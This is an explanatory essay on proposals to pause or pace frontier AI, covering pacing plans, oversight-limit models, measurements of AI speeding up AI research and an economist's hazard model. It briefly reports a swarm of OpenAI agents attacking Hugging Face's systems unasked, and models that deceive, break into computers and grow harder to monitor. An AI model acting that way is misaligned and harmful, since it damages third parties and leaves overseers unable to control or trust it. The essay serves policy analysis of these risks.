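# Whether a pause on frontier AI would let humanity keep pace, and what being left behind would mean

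## What a pause would stop, and who has proposed one

A pause on frontier AI would stop the training or use of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, either until a fixed date or until developers or governments meet some condition. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs intended to surpass them. People have called for such pauses since at least 2023 to give safety research, law and society time to catch up. A milder idea, pacing, would slow AI development without stopping it.

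The proposals differ widely in scope and length. The best-known one would have paused one class of training run for six months, while a bill now before the US Congress would permanently ban some systems. Comparing them is easier if you know how a company makes a frontier model and what it does with the model afterwards.

### From training run to release

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in vast amounts of text, code and images. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.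 Developers use these later stages to add skills and for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Once training ends, the company runs the model to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks on its own. Both training and running a model require compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

Lawmakers can also define the frontier by compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published a framework for regulating developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology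 advisers, thinks Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold that is far too low. An opinion column, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, relays his complaint that a start-up which adapts a freely available 10^25 model would presumably have to comply with all the rules. The column puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. The revenue and spending thresholds in the published framework would exempt most start-ups, so the complaint is valid only if the text before Congress leaves them out. Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated, though, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. Anthropic itself suggests yearly reviews and an eventual move to thresholds based on what models can do.

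A pause could apply at several points along this path. The most direct option is to stop new training runs. Companies could still sell their existing models and find better ways to use them.

A stop on internal use would cover models that outsiders have not yet seen. Companies use new models in-house before releasing them, partly for AI research. That raises the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with less and less human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Code shipped is a crude measure of research progress, and the figure comes from a company that sells AI models. Still, if models do speed up AI development,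 a rule that applies only at public release comes too late to affect it. It would keep a dangerous model away from criminals and careless customers but let its developer use it freely to build the next one.

Chip production is the earliest stage a pause could stop, and stopping it would take the longest to have an effect because chips already in data centres would keep working. If only training stopped, chips made in the meantime would be available when it resumed. Export controls are a partial version of a production halt, aimed at one country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off China's remote access to data centres, as InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

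### Six months, or for good

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. OpenAI could have kept selling and using GPT-4 during the pause. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time on shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. No laboratory complied.

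Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades, declined to sign the letter because he thought its signatories were asking for too little. In *Time* magazine the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

A version of that demand reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also halt other advanced AI development until a new federal department had its rules in place. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

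What a ban on superintelligence would stop depends largely on how it defines the term. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets a much lower threshold. It includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A strict regulator might decide that some models already on sale meet this definition.

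### Asking for the option to slow down

Others want governments to build the means of slowing down now and decide later whether to use them. In June 2026 Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published a post that SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a call for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow development of new frontier models. But in the sentence that drew the most attention, Anthropic wrote only that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up.

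The following month 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world may need to "buy time", that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing on its own, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier together.

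Some people were skeptical of these appeals. The blogger manton (2026) remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's June post came days after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The timing is a fair reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely. It is a weaker reason to doubt the July statement, because the signatories work for competing companies, although nearly all of those companies are incumbents that stand to gain if newcomers have to wait.

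### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

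Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators employee-like access to check that they kept their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also did not think the 2023 letter had been right, because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared slowing down to study them to doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

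At the end of November he turned part of the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline has five principles, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe the principles in some detail.

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
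2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, on the pattern of bank supervision.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
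5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values himself.

The waiting period is the most concrete of the five, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. Amodei compares it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The delay would give human researchers time to examine a new model before it helped develop its successor. Even if training took no time at all, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit the loop to between four and six rounds a year, but it would not limit how much each round improved the model. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called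 the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He has a point, since the rule would prevent a new round every week but still leave plenty of room for progress to accelerate.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the approach itself. They argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to tell reliably how dangerous a given model might become, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on that kind of judgement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay and has more doubts about Anthropic than about the text. He told readers to judge the company by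 its lobbying, and said the only federal bill it has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also highlights this verdict. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that only the worry about authoritarian states depends on who else pauses. He wants Amodei to say whether a halt would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, a question Amodei's essay leaves open.

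Pacing and pausing are also more alike than the terms suggest. A regulator who blocks a company's next training run until its safeguards improve has imposed a conditional pause on that company. Amodei opposes a general stop that applies whether or not a developer has met the standard.

### Buying time, or handing it to someone else

The argument for a pause is that a society that waits can still go ahead later, with better tests and laws, but may be unable to recover if it loses control of a powerful system. If capability is growing faster than people's ability to understand and correct these systems, delay preserves the ability to respond. Amodei accepts this part of the argument. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if the time is well spent on alignment.

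Opponents answer that a pause only moves development elsewhere, an effect known as displacement. If the most careful developers stop, they argue, the others will build the same systems a little later, and the people in charge of those systems will be those who cared least about the danger. The developers who stopped will have lost their influence over the outcome. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument when the company loosened its own safety policy, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026).

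Kaplan also signed the July statement, which is consistent because one can believe that more time would be valuable and that stopping alone would not provide it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment as a signatory that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. For this group, the case for a pause depends almost entirely on whether rivals would stop together, and on how soon they would catch up if they did not.

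### The US government's position in December 2026

The Trump administration opposes a slowdown and relies on voluntary commitments from the companies. Two days after Amodei's September essay, and after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed the call to slow down, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The main reason is China, since Trump treats leadership in AI as a contest between the two countries and wants minimal regulation to keep the American lead, as *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains. At the United Nations on 22 September, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He seems to have meant AI in general, since he had just told his administration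 to replace the word "artificial" with "super" in its documents.

A week later he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group had 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend the federal government's role in overseeing it, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026).

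On 3 December officials met the signatories and set some deadlines, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of these commitments would stop or delay a training run.

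The public is more worried about AI than the president is. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI as Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Those answers do not show that a majority would support a pause. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in which it was introduced, but a new Congress convenes in January, and Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days, counted from early October, run out at the end of January.

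## What "keeping pace" and "left behind" mean

People who warn that AI will leave someone behind can mean that humanity may lose control of AI systems, that workers or poor countries may lose out economically, or that one state, company or public may lose power to another. A pause could ease one of these problems and make another worse, so both supporters and opponents of a pause warn about being "left behind".

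### Behind AI, behind its owners or behind a rival

Being left behind can mean that people lose control of the AI systems themselves. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks gains in AI capability have begun to outstrip "our adaptive capacity". He argues that human work was slow enough to leave time between models, which researchers used to test each new model and prepare for its effects. He expects that time to disappear if AI systems take over AI research.

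Someone can lose out economically even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Anthropic claims that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee directs many AI agents. This is good for the 100 but may be very bad for a competitor's staff or for a country whose firms cannot afford the agents.

Power can shift in the same way. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, say AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI progress doubled in speed, a three-month delay would hide as much progress from the public as a six-month delay does now. Fist and Khan worry that a company could gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion during such a delay. They call the concern speculative for AI, but note that the United Fruit Company was powerful enough to lobby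 successfully for a military coup in Guatemala. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also warned against concentrating advanced AI in a few companies or countries, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports.

In a June post, Anthropic favoured having the option of a pause so that society could "keep up", but warned that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". The first claim is about people keeping pace with AI, and the second is about developers keeping pace with their rivals. OpenAI faced both problems in September 2026, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety, accepting what it called a real competitive cost in order to reduce the risk from its own systems. People who oppose a pause because rivals would get ahead still have to weigh that risk against the risk of losing control,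 and so do people who support one.

### Where the comparison with a race fails

A race has one track, a finish line and runners whose speeds do not depend on each other. This description fits rival companies fairly well but fits people and AI systems badly.

AI systems advance unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, working on their own, completed 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the software that runs finished models. An AI system can be well ahead of people at one job and well behind at a closely related one. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) adds that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each point means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. This makes it hard to say how far ahead a system is, or whether its lead is growing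 faster than before.

It's also unclear where the race would end. People will have to oversee AI for as long as they use it, so they never finally win. Competition between companies might end if the first company to fully automate AI research got so far ahead that nobody could catch up. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed and does not want a race with a sole winner, but stating that preference does not make a sole winner any less likely.

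The biggest problem with describing humanity and AI as runners in a race is that people build and fund AI, and also use it to oversee AI. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude reads proposed code changes. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Better AI can therefore help people check more, and a halt to AI development could slow some oversight work. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* expressed the hope that a gradual transition would let society and AI "co-evolve", which describes the relationship better than a race does.

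Still, humanity sets the pace of AI only as a whole. No single developer does, and each is reluctant to slow down alone.

Even if AI systems became better than people at nearly everything, people would not automatically lose authority over them. Patients decide whether to have operations they could not perform themselves, and ministers direct scientists whose work they do not understand. But these arrangements depend on second opinions, courts, professional licences and the power to dismiss someone, and they can fail when the expert controls the information. Fist and Khan mention Purdue Pharma, which misled US regulators to sell more opioids even though the regulators had legal power over it.

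AI could be a harder case, because the only second opinion of similar quality might come from another AI. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It also thinks humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

In the sense that matters for control, people keep pace with AI as long as its capability stays within the oversight limit, the highest level at which people can still understand, check and correct an AI with the methods they have. This limit may be well above human ability, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

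### Pace as a comparison of rates

Suppose researchers could measure AI capability and the oversight limit in the same units. AI starts at 0 and gains 15 units a year, while the oversight limit starts at 15 and gains 5. After *t* years, AI is at 15*t* and the limit is at 15 + 5*t*. They are equal when 10*t* = 15, after a year and a half.

Now suppose that every developer stops at once for a year. AI stays at 0 and the limit rises to 20. When development resumes, AI gains on the limit by 10 units a year and reaches it two years later, at year 3. The one-year pause delays the crossing by 18 months because oversight improves during the pause. After year 3, though, AI pulls away as fast as it would have without the pause.

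The table shows some other cases. Each one changes only what the left-hand column describes.

| Case | When AI reaches the oversight limit |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 years |
| Development stops for the first year | 3 years |
| AI gains 10 a year | 3 years |
| AI gains 5 a year | Never |
| The limit gains 10 a year | 3 years |
| The limit gains 15 a year | Never |
| AI gains 20 a year | 1 year |
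| AI gains 30 a year | 0.6 years (about 7 months) |

A single pause would delay the point at which AI reaches the oversight limit. It could change the outcome if people used the time to find methods that made the limit rise faster for good. Repeated pauses could also change the outcome by lowering AI's average rate of gain. Two years of pause for every year of development would reduce that rate in this example from 15 units a year to 5, and AI would never reach the limit. A rule that stopped developers whenever safeguards fell behind, and let them resume only once the safeguards had caught up, would work in much the same way.

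The example makes two assumptions that favour a pause. It first assumes that the oversight limit keeps rising by 5 units while development is stopped. If safety researchers could learn nothing without newer models, the limit would stay at 15 and the pause would delay the crossing by only a year, to year 2.5. It also assumes that AI resumes from where it stopped. If AI immediately jumped to the 15 units it would have reached anyway, the crossing would come at year 1.5, as if nobody had paused.

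Real proposals and decisions can be sorted the same way. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. That is a short pause by one company. In the example, a six-week pause by every developer would delay the crossing by nine weeks.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a lasting limit, set by international agreement, on how much frontier capability could grow each year. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. In the example, AI could grow by 15 units a year until it was close to the oversight limit, and then only as fast as the limit rose.

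NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. One detail is how to measure capability. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers can calculate and compare perplexity, but Lewis's objection applies to it too. The same improvement in prediction could make one model slightly more useful and another much harder to oversee.

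Some supporters of pacing want less than any of this. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, because they expect AI progress to speed up enormously. In the example, holding AI to 20 units a year when it would otherwise have gained 30 would delay the crossing by less than five months. Ball's version makes sense if oversight can speed up too, or if today's methods have a large margin to spare.

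### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a range of software tasks and records how long human experts take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to Anthropic's June post, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

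Anthropic estimates that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. The UK AI Security Institute reached about the same figure in May 2026, using the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. At this rate the horizon grows eightfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

The recent figures are very uncertain, however. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite has few very long tasks, and that METR had to guess how long many of them take humans. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much harder a task it could have solved. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration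 might be a statistical artefact. METR's estimate for the next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, which METR called the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

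Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern in April. The three measures that showed acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. A rapid rise in the time horizon is good evidence of progress in these areas, but much weaker evidence of progress in other kinds of work.

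OpenAI's internal figures are also much lower than METR's. In October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is messier than METR's tests and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. He finds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

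Naam is right that a 12-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can do 12 hours of ordinary office work. The OpenAI figures still show quick progress. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so these figures are not a clean measure of the speed of progress.

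### How much AI is speeding up AI research

How close recursive self-improvement is depends on how much AI development AI systems already do. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At OpenAI, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, an elevenfold rise, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. But the researchers said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had still come mainly from humans.

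Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models can choose a research direction. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. Selecting moments when the researcher had made a mistake favours the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models beat it only about 20 per cent of the time.

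The most thorough estimate of the overall effect came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number.

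Anthropic had published lower estimates of at least 1.5 times in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

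Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him agreeing that AI is speeding up the company's research but adding that "it’s hard to say exactly how much". METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent period look better by comparison.

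In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in an earlier risk report. Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company would not move 12 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If AI did 80 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project could go at most five times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

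Fist and Khan think it is still unclear how much automation will speed up AI progress. They say shortages of compute or data, or diminishing returns to research, could keep capabilities growing at roughly the current rate even as AI takes over more of the work. Skills learned on checkable problems may also fail to carry over to messier ones. They note that Epoch AI's index of released models showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. OpenAI's figures are also less dramatic than Anthropic's. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI found for the whole frontier.

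METR's findings make these doubts less reassuring but don't remove them. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles. Fist and Khan themselves expect a dramatic acceleration to become more likely as companies get closer to full automation. One leading company has probably doubled its speed on the tasks that are easiest to test, which would matter a great deal if it continued. In the invented example, doubling AI's rate from 15 to 30 units a year brings the crossing forward from 18 months to about seven.

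Nobody has a comparable figure for the oversight limit, so nobody can say when a real crossing would come. Hammond takes METR's trouble in measuring the newest models as a sign that oversight is already falling behind. OpenAI's researchers recorded 77 per cent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, but the oversight limit will rise only if that work produces methods that succeed on more capable models.

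## Whether extra time makes AI systems safer

Supporters of a slowdown want more safety work done before each new level of AI capability arrives. Alignment researchers would have more time to find better training methods. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, might learn to spot a dangerous aim before the model acted on it. Testers could test models in more situations before release, and security staff could build better barriers to stop models from escaping or being stolen.

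How much extra time improves safety depends on whether the results of safety research carry over to later models. A month spent finding a training method that stops one model from lying does much more good if the method also works on the next ten models than if it fails on the next one.

### Whether weak models can teach researchers enough

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse, because nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt and researchers need to test their ideas on models and learn from what goes wrong. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They mostly wrote theory and philosophy, and in her view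 much of it was useless or misleading.

Amodei also thinks the AI models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

Belrose's argument applies whenever a pause begins, because the next model might teach researchers something that the current ones can't. But researchers would be much better off in a pause today than they were before GPT-3. They would still have models to study that can plan, deceive and break into computers, and METR already struggles to measure what the newest ones can do. The argument is stronger against a ten-year pause than a ten-month one, because researchers would eventually run out of new things to learn from the same models.

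A pause also has to leave room for safety research, which is difficult. Belrose thinks alignment and capability research are almost inseparable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models both better behaved and more useful. A regulator who banned everything that might improve a model would also ban much of alignment research.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* largely accepts this point. It expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart. It would instead require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would be funding research that its competitors could read. The share might start at 5 per cent, low enough to do little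 harm if all of it went into capability research, and rise to 25 per cent if the scheme worked.

Requiring companies to publish their experiments also has a drawback, because they would be reluctant to use their best unpublished methods, so the results might be less informative about their real models. The research would still speed up AI to some extent. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that putting 25 per cent of compute into safety would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5 per cent into capability research.

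### Li Gan's model of a year's delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much protection extra time could provide. The model's three main quantities are compute (*K*), capability (*F*) and safety knowledge (*S*). It covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering (*F* = 0) to an AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task (*F* = 1). At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

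Capability grows according to this equation:

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

The left-hand side is the speed of progress. On the right, *x* is the share of compute that goes into capability research, so *xK* is the amount. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. φ(*F*) is how productive research is when aided by a model of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models help to build their successors, and compute doubles every six months. As a result, capability takes about 15 months to get halfway but only three more to get the rest of the way.

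A second equation gives the danger:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard, roughly the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, if they haven't already. The first term in the brackets, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of capability *F* in use. The second is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable model. It depends on k(F), the danger of each unit of progress, and on how quickly progress happens. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards through the factor e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves them.

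Safety research at its usual 5 per cent of compute adds 0.086 to *S* each month. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a year of this research adds about 1.03 to *S* and multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period. Gan starts from a 75 per cent chance at full speed, for which *H* is 1.39. A year's pause at the beginning multiplies *H* by about 0.36, which reduces it to about 0.49 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 per cent. The models already in use are slightly dangerous during the extra year, which adds 0.018 to *H* and raises the chance to 40 per cent.

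Gan chose the monthly figure of 0.086 so that the answer would be 40 per cent. Both the 75 and the 40 come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as an example and said it was highly uncertain. Its 40 per cent was for a system in which outside experts assess each company's risk and the government caps it, which Gan treated as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The fall in risk is therefore an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control.

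Many experts would also start from a much lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. If a year of research multiplied later hazard by 0.36, a 10 per cent risk would fall to about 4 per cent.

### What the developer does with the year

The model is more useful for comparing ways to use a pause. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no compute of its own, because researchers can study models that customers are already using. The other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to safety. If a developer stopped capability research and moved all of that compute to safety, it would have 11 times as much for safety, but its researchers would learn only about twice as fast.

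The table applies Gan's formulas to a one-year pause at the start, on the assumption that development then continues exactly as it would have without the pause. This leaves out any compute that builds up during the pause.

| During the year | Added to *S* | Later hazard multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn nothing | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 0.52 | 0.60 | 57% |
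| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 1.03 | 0.36 | 40% |
| Capability research's compute moves to safety | 2.23 | 0.11 | 15% |

If Belrose were completely right and alignment research stalled, the pause would leave people slightly worse off than no pause. The gap between the second and fourth rows is large. A law that stopped training but let companies sell as much as possible would be easier to enforce, and the AI Futures Project suggests something similar as a stopgap. But such a law would waste much of the extra time if safety research responds to compute as Gan assumes.

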